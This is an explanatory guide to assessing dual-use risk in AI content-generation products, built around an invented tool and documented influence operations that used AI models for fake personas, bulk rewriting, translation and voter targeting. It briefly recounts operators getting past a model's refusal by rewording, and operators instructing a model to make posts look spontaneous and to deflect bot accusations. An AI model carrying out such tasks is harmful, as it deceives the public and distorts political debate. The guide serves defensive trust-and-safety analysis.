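# Dual-use risk in generative AI products: how tools for personalised content serve influence operations, and what safeguards can do

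## What makes a personalised content generator a dual-use product

A dual-use product is one whose ordinary functions serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and personalised content generators fit that description closely. These AI products write, translate, illustrate or voice messages for audiences their customers describe. A bakery can get one post for commuters and another for parents, and a charity can put a single appeal into six languages. Marketers use the term personalisation for fitting a message to a person or group using what the sender knows about them. People who want to sway a foreign election or discredit a dissident while hiding their identity need to tailor messages in much the same way.

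The overlap between marketing and influence operations predates the current models. Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024), in *AI in Precision Persuasion*, a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, counted groups of inauthentic accounts (social media accounts that misrepresent who runs them) among the indirect methods of digital marketing. They also simulated a campaign with the models of early 2024 and found that even sparse data about an audience was enough to produce messages for a narrow segment of it.

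### Influence operations and their neighbours

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. This definition closely follows the one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) also required the effort to rely at least partly on covert activity.

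Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a looser definition, in which concealment is typical but not essential. Its list of cases includes staff and contractors of Russian state outlets who used Anthropic's model, Claude, to edit material that Sputnik and RT then published. Under the narrower definition, a broadcast that RT puts out under its own name is open propaganda. It becomes part of an influence operation once the same people pass its claims through outlets that look independent. A company that adopts the looser definition has to decide what to do about openly state-run customers.

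Open advocacy can be one-sided, emotional and relentless without becoming an influence operation, as long as the tenants' union or party behind it speaks in its own name. Advertising normally has an identifiable sponsor and something to sell, but *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a study of marketing to children in California, argues that AI-made adverts increasingly pass for peer talk or entertainment. Disguised selling is a consumer-protection problem rather than an influence operation, because it has no political or public aim. Astroturfing, which means making a paid or directed campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, is an influence operation when the subject is public affairs, even if the cause is good.

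Fraud uses many of the same tools, but its aim is to take money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into making cold contact, stirring the target's emotions and extracting a payment. It also shows how one actor can work both openly and covertly. Users linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated some posts for accounts that carried the Rybar name and others for X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to it.

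Hiding one's name does not make a message part of an influence operation. François (2019) points out in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* that anonymity and pseudonyms protect vulnerable people who could not otherwise join a debate. Posing as thirty unconnected citizens differs from a dissident's use of a pen name because it makes one person's view look like the view of many.

### How the product works

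Postwright, an invented product, sells audience-specific posts to small organisations. It has 40,000 active accounts: 31,000 small businesses, 6,500 charities and community groups, and 2,500 political and issue campaigns. Together they produce about 1.2 million posts a month. Postwright has no language model of its own, so it pays a model developer for access through a programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another.

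Suppose a food bank needs drivers. A staff member types a brief covering what the post should say, what readers should do, and by when. She then picks audiences, such as retired people with a car and students who are free at weekends, each with a few lines of description. The food bank's brand voice is already on file as style instructions and some old posts. Postwright's software combines all this with the social network's length limit into one block of text and sends it to the model, a step known as the model call. The model has no information about who the customer is or where the words will end up beyond what that block contains.

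The software repeats the call for each audience and asks for several wordings. Two audiences, five wordings and three languages make thirty variants from one brief. The staff member approves the ones she likes, and a scheduler publishes them on the food bank's connected social accounts. The software then collects clicks and replies, and includes the posts that performed best as examples in the next call.

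Large advertising platforms run a more elaborate version of this loop. Kopp describes it in six layers (data collection, profiling, targeting, content generation, interaction and measurement), with the results of each round used to improve the next. On Meta's and Google's systems, advertisers increasingly set only a goal and the software chooses both the audience and the words, whereas Postwright's customers still choose their own audiences.

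Postwright also translates into 25 languages and offers up to 50 variants per brief. Agencies on the top plan get an API. Avatar video, with a stock or cloned voice, costs extra, and 300 accounts are trying out an agent that posts and answers comments without asking for approval each time. Other companies sell these functions separately, and most of them have already turned up in influence operations:

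- **Chat assistants** handle one request at a time from a person at a keyboard. The Russian operators in OpenAI's August 2026 case used ChatGPT in this way.
- **Programming interfaces** take requests in bulk from the customer's own software. Anthropic found a lone operator in Bangladesh whose program ordered fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts.
- **Marketing tools** add stored audiences, scheduling and feedback. The functions are so close to those of a covert campaign that one Kenyan operator ran political posts and retail promotions through the same template.
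- **Avatar video** gives a script a synthetic presenter. A network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK used avatars styled as average Iranians. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russia-origin operation, apparently the work of a marketing company, that made its videos with other firms' AI tools.
- **Cloned voice** reproduces a particular speaker from recordings. It lets a founder narrate in a language she does not speak, and it is risky for the obvious reason that listeners treat a familiar voice as proof of who is talking.
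- **Agents that manage accounts** post, reply and keep notes over many steps. The MEK-linked network had a shared agent read roughly 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name.

### Three routes to harm

A harmful actor can repurpose the product, trick the model, or build a separate tool.

Tricking the model means getting it to produce something its rules forbid, often by rewording a request it has refused. The people behind a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia tried this on Claude. According to Anthropic, the model identified one of their documents as material for political defamation, and they then negotiated milder wording and carried on building. Several things help a provider respond to such tricks, since the forbidden output is recognisable, the refusal leaves a record, and engineers can train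 the model against them.

Building a separate tool usually means running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer seeing what they do with it. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the user's reports described locally run Chinese models in the wider effort. A product's safeguards can't stop an operation from using other models, but they can keep the product from contributing.

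Repurposing means using a product's normal functions for a harmful end, without breaking or tricking anything. It is the hardest of the three for a provider to deal with because there may be nothing wrong with the output. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that generated short comments blaming data centres for rising household electricity costs. Likely inauthentic accounts posted the comments on X with links to legitimate news stories. An American worried about electricity bills might write the same comment and attach the same link, and Postwright would rightly produce it for a consumer group.

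Such a post is harmful because of its concealed source and the coordination and scale behind it. In OpenAI's August 2026 case, the model wrote isolated promotional posts for articles by the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community with an Israeli address. Promoting a think tank's article is a very ordinary request for a marketing tool. The deception lay in the institute. The people promoting it were working from Russia, and 34 of the 36 articles that investigators sampled from its website were copied from elsewhere.

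Coordination is just as hard to detect from a request. One user in the Rybar case asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. Postwright's variants button is meant for requesting several wordings like this. The deception came later, when the tweets were posted as if by six unrelated people.

Anthropic describes the resulting blind spot from the provider's side. It may see an operation while the operators are planning and writing, but it can't see what happens after they publish the material, which is usually when a social network first comes across the operation. Postwright can see somewhat more than its model developer because its scheduler lists the social accounts each customer has connected. The list doesn't help if a customer copies the text out and posts it by hand.

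Operators sometimes type their intentions into the prompt. Those promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Such prompts are not a reliable warning, because a careful operator can leave these instructions out. The published cases probably overstate how often prompts reveal an operator's intentions, since they include only the operations investigators caught.

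### Actor, behaviour and content

Because investigators can tell so little from the text alone, they look at an operation's actors, behaviour and content, which François set out in 2019 as the "ABC" of disinformation. The actors are those who knowingly run the campaign and hide their identity and purpose. Behaviour covers the techniques, automated or manual, that let a few people look like many. Content is the posts themselves, and François thought regulators had concentrated on it probably because it is the most visible of the three.

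A platform can remove accounts for their behaviour alone. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, saying it was acting on coordination and fake accounts rather than what they had posted. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians in the material, but Facebook's grounds for removal did not depend on them.

François worried that social networks could see actors and behaviour far better than outsiders could. Postwright, as a content generator, has all of the content but only some information about the actor (billing details, login locations and the language of the prompts), and it sees only the behaviour that passes through its scheduler. A review of the text alone therefore covers what Postwright can see most fully, but the text is often the least important part of a repurposing case.

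Pamment, in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*, later added degree and effect to the ABC framework. Effect on people's beliefs is very hard to establish while a campaign is running. Degree, in the sense of how far the material has spread, is easier to establish, and investigators have a common scale for it.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo started from the difficulty of measuring changed minds. Outsiders rarely know what an operation wanted to achieve, and many other things move opinion at the same time. But a message has to reach a community before it can influence anyone there, and researchers can track it as it passes from one community to the next. The Breakout Scale sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. These examples are Nimmo's:

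| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the community where it began | A 2017 Polish astroturfing campaign produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| Two | Spread on one platform, or presence on several without spread | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
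| Three | Spread on several platforms, but not into mainstream media | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the material | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian-run website |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeated the false claim that Syria's White Helmets rescue group was fake |
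| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's leak of hacked Democratic Party emails in 2016 led the party's chair to resign |

A category describes an operation at one moment, and operations can move down as well as up. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations in its September 2026 report: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three, and one in Category Four. The Category Four operation was Russian-run and broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

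The ratings need careful reading. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Under Nimmo's wording, an operation on many platforms without breakout belongs in Category Two. A higher category also does not always mean a bigger audience. OpenAI placed a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement. The Rybar-linked operation was rated lower, at the high end of Category Three, even though one of its tweets got more than 150,000 views.

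The rating also applies to the whole operation, not to the generator used for some of its posts. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three, and the campaign would have received the same rating if the operators had written every post themselves.

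## Match the product's features to the work of an influence operation

A team assessing a dual-use product starts by listing its features. For each feature, the team records the company's intended use, how an influence operation would use it, and what else the operation would need. Without that last entry, every feature looks equally alarming, since almost any writing function could help a propagandist somehow.

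The food bank uses Postwright's audience picker to address retired drivers and students separately. An influence operation could use it to give each group a different reason to distrust the same politician. The picker alone would be of limited use to the operators, who would still have to know which groups were worth dividing, own accounts those groups would believe, and find a way to get them to see the posts.

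The misuse entry should come from a documented case wherever there is one. Published threat reports show what operators spent their time on, and much of it looks like office work rather than the dramatic scenarios a brainstorm can produce. Anthropic has described three operations that together used most of the functions Postwright sells. All three fit the pattern of influence-as-a-service, in which a business runs influence operations for paying clients, so they resemble a marketing company's work more closely than a state agency's campaign would.

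### Rewriting and translation

Postwright will rework any text a customer pastes in. A café owner might use this to shorten a press release, or a charity to make its annual report more readable. An influence operation can use the same feature to rework other people's journalism.

Anthropic found an account doing this in bulk and traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The account supplied about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other inauthentic accounts commented on the material. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real reporters. The operators had it slant the same story in opposite political directions for different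 audiences. They also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

The prompts specified a fixed output structure, web formatting, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, which helped the sites rank in search results. Any publisher's web team might ask for the same, so a reader couldn't tell from such a request that the newspaper doesn't exist.

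The agency needed much more than text. It registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, hosted the sites together, and published the articles under the names of invented journalists. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July of that year, and many had AI-generated profile photos. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. A rewriting function can adjust the tone, but publishing the articles together required control of all the sites.

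Anthropic saw signs that one or more of the agency's customers had a stake in that conflict, though it could not establish who had commissioned the articles. It counted 318 articles about Congo, most of them supporting the government's position. Those 318 made up less than 4% of the total. The rest may have served other clients or just made the sites look like newspapers. If many of those articles were filler, a large part of the operation's requests had no obvious political purpose, and a reviewer who read a handful could easily have seen nothing odd.

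Translation has an equally ordinary use at Postwright, where charities rely on it to reach people who don't read English. An influence operation can use it instead of hiring native speakers, who are expensive and might expose the operation. The Iranian state-aligned operators in Anthropic's report worked in six languages and planned to work in 20. Fluent translation also hides where a writer comes from, and the Russian promoters of the Burke Institute wanted ChatGPT to do this for them. They still needed accounts that could pass as local and someone who knew which arguments would sound right to local readers.

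### Audience segments

Postwright's audiences are short typed descriptions, whereas the commercial platform Anthropic found targeting Malaysia used census and electoral data, including millions of voter records. Its operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They concentrated on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive divisions in Malaysian politics. The platform also managed more than a thousand fake X accounts, ran a news site called Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. In their own documents, the operators advertised it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

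Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. According to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), the company denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" and said it was checking whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets. Malaysia's communications regulator is investigating. Anthropic says the people behind the platform had sought a contract with the regulator, but it found no evidence that they got one. Morden (2026), in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, reported on 23 November that the inquiry had stalled while the regulator waited for Anthropic to reply. Matching the product's features to an influence operation depends more on what the platform did than on who sold it, but Anthropic is also the only source for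 what it did.

A bakery and a campaign both have good reasons to divide their audiences. The Malaysian case differed partly in the data used. The MEK-linked operation went further. Its operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, which a bakery would not need to know.

Postwright's picker holds no such records, and it writes for a group without finding its members or delivering anything to them. But the missing data is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because Haiduchyk and colleagues found that sparse data can be enough. If Postwright later let customers import contact lists or voter files, the import function should have its own row in the table and a much worse rating than the picker.

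### Bulk variants

Marketers ask for several versions of a post because they don't know which one will work. An influence operation can post all the versions at once, each from a different account, so that they seem to come from many people.

The Kenyan operator who used one template for politics and retail worked in batches of 50 posts. One batch praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator had chosen the topic, talking points and hashtags beforehand, and told Claude to make the posts look spontaneous. Anthropic concluded that the model was useful to the operation mainly for producing posts in volume and making them look authentic.

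Fifty is also the most variants Postwright will produce from one brief. Lowering the limit would not achieve much. A customer could match the French network's 8,913 articles in number, though not in length, with 179 briefs at 50 texts each, or 892 briefs at ten each. At ten briefs a day, the lower limit would extend the work from under three weeks to about three months, and honest customers would lose a function they pay for. The Rybar case also showed that small batches are useful to operators.

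To make variants of a message look like the views of many people, an operation needs accounts to post them from, or it has to buy fake engagement. For *Social Media Manipulation*, NATO StratCom COE in Riga bought fake engagement and found it relatively cheap but very uneven. After 72 hours, sellers had delivered 340% of the expected comments on Instagram adverts, roughly 25% on X and 21% on YouTube, and none on TikTok. An entry that just reads "needs accounts or fake engagement" therefore hides how much the difficulty varies by platform.

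### Consistent voice and decisions on when to engage

A brand voice keeps the food bank's writing consistent no matter which volunteer is writing. Influence operators need the same consistency for the people they invent, each of whom has to keep a recognisable voice for months.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment, and Claude wrote its comments in the appropriate language. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's fuller account of the case, reports that the operators kept a structured record for every persona. This let them track and update the personas' attributes, themes and past engagement across many accounts at the same time. The instructions were to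 reply with humour or sarcasm if someone accused an account of being a bot.

A Postwright voice file is simpler and doesn't record whom an account has argued with. But an agency on the top plan can keep a separate voice for each client, and a file that describes a disillusioned voter in Nairobi is technically no different from one that describes a florist.

Anthropic thought the novel part of the 2025 case was the use of Claude to decide, before writing anything, whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, according to what the client wanted. Ignoring some posts is useful because an account that reacts to everything probably looks automated. The Hacker News reports at least four client campaigns, whose aims included promoting the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and supporting politicians in Kenya. The personas engaged with tens of thousands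 of real accounts. Nothing went viral, but the operators wanted long, steady contact and mostly pushed moderate opinions. Anthropic found the campaigns consistent with state backing but could not confirm it.

Postwright's trial agent makes very similar choices for a café. It answers a question about Monday opening hours, thanks a regular, and ignores an obvious troll. But it writes as the café, and customers know whom they are talking to, while the personas in the 2025 case looked like a hundred strangers joining other people's conversations.

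An operation with such an agent would still need accounts, personas and a client's instructions. It would need far fewer staff, because the agent would read the conversations and decide where to join in. It is less certain how much human direction the agent would need. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a system that needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively on its own. Anthropic has since released stronger models. The 2025 business didn't depend on full autonomy. Its own software kept the records and carried out the actions, while Claude made the choices and wrote the text.

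### Performance dashboards

Postwright's dashboard shows a customer which posts drew clicks and replies. The Malaysian platform's dashboards did this too, but the operators also built them to run the fake accounts and track the likes and views those accounts produced for each target. They built the dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One setting fixed how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account, intended to support him.

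The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for another senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them because they came from the operators' own software. A business that sells influence has a reason to show clients large numbers, so the dashboards may have been as useful for sales as for running the campaign.

A reporting page helps an influence operation much less than a control panel does. Social networks already display likes and replies, which a patient operator can count for free. Postwright's feedback loop helps slightly more than a reporting page, because it could improve an operation's messages without anyone studying the audience.

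The Malaysian case also shows a weakness in matching features one at a time. The operators had no ready-made feature for managing fake accounts, so they built one with a general coding tool. Software that a Postwright reviewer marks in a row as "would need its own software" used to be a serious obstacle, but now it often takes a few days to build. The API on Postwright's top plan also deserves a row, because it lets customers connect the text generator to whatever they have built.

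### Which features deserve most scrutiny

Rewriting, translation and bulk variants mainly save an influence operation writing time. Other features help with work beyond writing: the audience picker helps with targeting, and the agent and the scheduler can coordinate accounts. Avatars, cloned voices and voice files can help create a false identity.

These other features should get most of the scrutiny. If the French agency had published its 8,913 articles on one site under its own name, it would have been running a low-quality content farm with incoherent politics. The invented newsrooms and reporters made it an influence operation. The 2025 service would have been an influence operation even if people had written every comment by hand, because a hundred personas were posing as independent citizens on behalf of a client.

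Cheap writing arguably made 70 fake newsrooms affordable, since few clients would pay for enough staff to fill them in 20 languages. That justifies watching how customers combine the writing tools with other features. But it is a poor reason to restrict the writing tools, because nearly every Postwright customer uses them and other products offer the same thing.

Some features also fall on both sides of the division. Malaysia Pulse took articles from legitimate Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under invented bylines. It treated material from Xinhua, CGTN, Sputnik and other state-aligned foreign outlets similarly, removing the attribution so that the articles passed as independent Malaysian reporting. Postwright takes requests to shorten an article, which saves time, through the same text box as requests to remove its source, which changes where readers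 think it came from.

After rating the features singly, the team should go through them again in pairs. Variants are fairly harmless with one X account but can become astroturfing with thirty. Voice files can make those thirty accounts sound like different people, and the agent can let them hold conversations. All of these combinations depend on the scheduler's ability to connect several accounts on the same network, which would be easy to leave off the list because it looks like routine infrastructure. An agency with thirty clients has an honest use for this ability, since it needs thirty accounts, each under a client's real name, but a single shop rarely needs more than one per network.

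### The completed table for Postwright

Severity in the table measures how much coordination, targeting or false identity a feature provides. A feature rated high can supply one of these almost by itself, while a feature rated medium does so in combination with something else. Features rated low mostly save time.

Dependence is how much legitimate customers would miss the feature. The threat reports don't measure this, so these ratings are judgements, and a real company should replace them with its own usage figures. The agent is the clearest case, as very few customers have it yet. The rows are ordered from high to low severity. Where severity is equal, the features customers depend on least come first, because restricting them harms honest users least.

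Two of the rankings are debatable. Avatars and cloned voices rank above the scheduler because they can give a false speaker a face or copy a real person's voice, although a single video can't look like a crowd. A skilled customer could use the API to rebuild several of the higher-ranked functions, but it gets only a medium rating because it supplies no accounts or identities of its own.

| Feature | Intended use | Use in an operation | What else the operation needs | Severity | Customer dependence |
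|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that posts and answers comments | Answer routine questions for a small business | Choose when invented people join a conversation, and write their replies | Accounts, personas, a client's aims | High | Low: 300 accounts on trial |
| Avatar video and cloned voice | Present a product or narrate in another language | Invent a citizen or imitate a real person | A script, recordings for a clone, somewhere to publish | High | Low: a paid extra |
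| Scheduling to several accounts on one network | Let an agency post for many clients | Release one client's message through many apparently separate people | Accounts that look real and survive the network's checks | High | Medium: agencies and chains need it |
| API | Connect Postwright to an agency's own software | Order text in fixed batches for a network of sites or accounts | Custom software, accounts or websites | Medium | Low: top plan only |
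| Audience segments | Address drivers and students differently | Aim divisive messages at religious or ethnic groups | Knowledge of local divisions, a means of delivery | Medium | High: the core of the product |
| Consistent voice | Keep a charity's style steady between volunteers | Keep an invented person believable for months | A persona, an account, a record of past exchanges | Medium | High: most customers store one |
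| Bulk variants | Find the wording that works best | Make one view look like many people's | Many accounts, or bought engagement | Medium | High: customers use it for routine testing |
| Performance dashboard | See which posts drew replies | Refine messages and show results to a client | Posts already in circulation | Low | Medium: useful, but networks show similar counts |
| Translation | Reach people who don't read English | Enter a foreign debate and hide the writer's origin | Local knowledge, accounts that pass as local | Low | Medium: essential for multilingual charities |
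| Rewriting | Shorten or simplify the customer's own text | Slant real journalism or remove its source | Source articles, a false outlet | Low | High: almost everyone uses it |

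## Estimate how much harm the product could add

The features table ranks Postwright's functions but doesn't show how much they would help an operation. The team therefore has to estimate uplift, which is how much more an operation could do with the product than without it. Uplift depends on three quantities: how far a message moves each person who reads it, how many real people read it, and how much material one worker can produce. A product can greatly increase one of these without changing the other two.

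Output is the easiest factor to see and to overinterpret. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Those items reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. That is about two and a half items per employee per week. One person who ordered 50 variants from each of ten Postwright briefs a day would have 2,500 texts after five days, about a thousand times the agency's weekly output per employee. The comparison is crude, since the agency's staff also built personas and ran Facebook groups. There is also no reason to expect that person to reach as many people as the agency did, let alone a thousand times more.

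Persuasion per reader is just as poor a guide to total harm. A long argument with a well-informed stranger can change someone's mind, but most people scroll past strangers. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have focused too much on how much a message persuades each person, when its mass effect also depends on how many people see it.

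### How far a message moves one reader

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive chat.

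In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word message instead of chatting, which is much closer to what Postwright produces. Chatting with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading its message did, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. The messages alone therefore moved readers about seven points.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. Of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under a different one. The errors don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

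These effects count as uplift only if a person couldn't have achieved them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations, using models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On ten UK policy questions, the models beat ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the questions themselves and were given paid time to prepare.

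Coaching the debaters against the model that had beaten them narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. The model normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. The lead fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points, only when the researchers held the model to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

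Most of Postwright's output is even more limited. A post is short and involves no exchange with the reader, so an operator who uses Postwright to write posts loses the advantage that let the models outperform people. Only the trial agent holds conversations.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison of AI and human one-way text, using text from real covert propaganda campaigns as the human baseline. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's result for 8,221 participants: AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 points and the human-written originals by 23. These figures don't compare directly with the seven points above, because studies measure agreement in different ways. But the small gap between the AI and human results suggests that an operation with competent writers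 would gain almost no persuasion per reader from a text generator.

Views of candidates may be harder to shift than views on policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters moved by around ten points. The effect was probably smaller in the US because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates.

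All these effects fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in conversation remained after a month. In the 2026 team's follow-up, five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The 2026 study also measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 14.7 pence more after talking to a model than after talking to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

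### What personalisation adds

Personalisation is what Postwright sells, so a reviewer might expect most of the danger to lie there. The early experiments on tailored messages disagreed.

Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to suit particular personality traits, political ideologies or moral values. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that suited the reader had more influence than messages that didn't.

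In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In their experiment with 8,587 participants, software passed people's demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote a message for each of them on the spot. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

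Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, then seemed to show that personalisation does make AI more persuasive. They had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal data such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. With the data, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. Without the data, its lead over humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

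Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team compared. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people to judge messages that suited them to a greater or lesser degree. This doesn't show that a tailored advert is better than a good advert written for everyone, because an advert written for extraverts may put introverts off. The 81% in the debate study comes from comparing GPT-4 holding personal data with a human who had none, so it mixes the effect of the data with any advantage the model already had. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored and untailored text from the same model and measured the change in opinion, which is the comparison Postwright's team needs.

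Hackenburg and colleagues repeated this comparison in their much larger 2025 experiments. They gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for holding it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and every method added less than one point. Bengio and colleagues still describe the evidence as mixed, because some studies have found gains of about three points.

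Postwright has less information to work with than any of these systems, only a few typed lines about a group. Half a point is probably a generous estimate of its tailoring's effect on each reader. But the experiments gave every participant a message, so they did not measure whether tailoring attracts more readers, which could also help an operation. On a feed, a commuter might read a post about bus fares from someone who seems to be another commuter, but ignore a general complaint about transport. In that case personalisation would bring in more readers without having more effect on each one.

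### Why a feed is different

The people in these studies had signed up for paid surveys, and screening removed those who didn't engage. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. That shows interest, but only among people who had already set aside time for a survey.

Both of Hackenburg's teams doubted that many people would hold long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a study. People on social networks have usually come for something else. Bengio and colleagues note that people in real life also encounter competing views and face greater consequences for being wrong.

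The experiments could understate some effects too. They tested one persuader at a time, whereas astroturfing relies on a reader seeing thirty apparently unconnected people agree. They also provide little evidence about what happens when someone sees the same claim every day for months. A single short post in a feed almost certainly has a smaller effect than the seven points measured in a survey, but a team can't assume the same of every use.

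### Output in a working operation

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured output before and after a real operation adopted a language model. DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten versions of other outlets' stories. The operators revealed their use of a language model by leaving parts of its instructions in the text, along with a notice that GPT-3 had generated one of the articles.

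The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers excluded the two months before the switch from this comparison because the site had slowed down then, which would have exaggerated the increase. Articles published after the switch also covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns and crime.

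The persuasion test had 880 American adults read from a set of articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main point, with no reliable difference between the periods. Readers also found the website equally credible in both.

So the operation produced more without becoming more persuasive. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. But copying and pasting was already very cheap, and an operation that had been paying people to write original articles could have gained much more.

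The extra articles may have indirectly helped false stories spread. Most of them served as background for more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of Congress repeated the yacht story. To anyone who followed the link, a site full of ordinary news looked more like a real newspaper. Wack and colleagues didn't test how much this mattered, but the possibility is a good reason not to dismiss filler as harmless.

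Other operations produced a lot of content but reached few real people. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed publicly documented campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, a company that maps online networks. They found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality stayed low and real audiences stayed small. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, yet its posts drew minimal engagement. Another network passed off Chinese state television's articles as independent news but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures.

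Badly made operations are easier to catch, so a review of known cases probably makes influence operations in general look clumsier than they are. This bias affects the finding about small audiences less, because an operation with a large audience attracts attention.

### Who actually reads it

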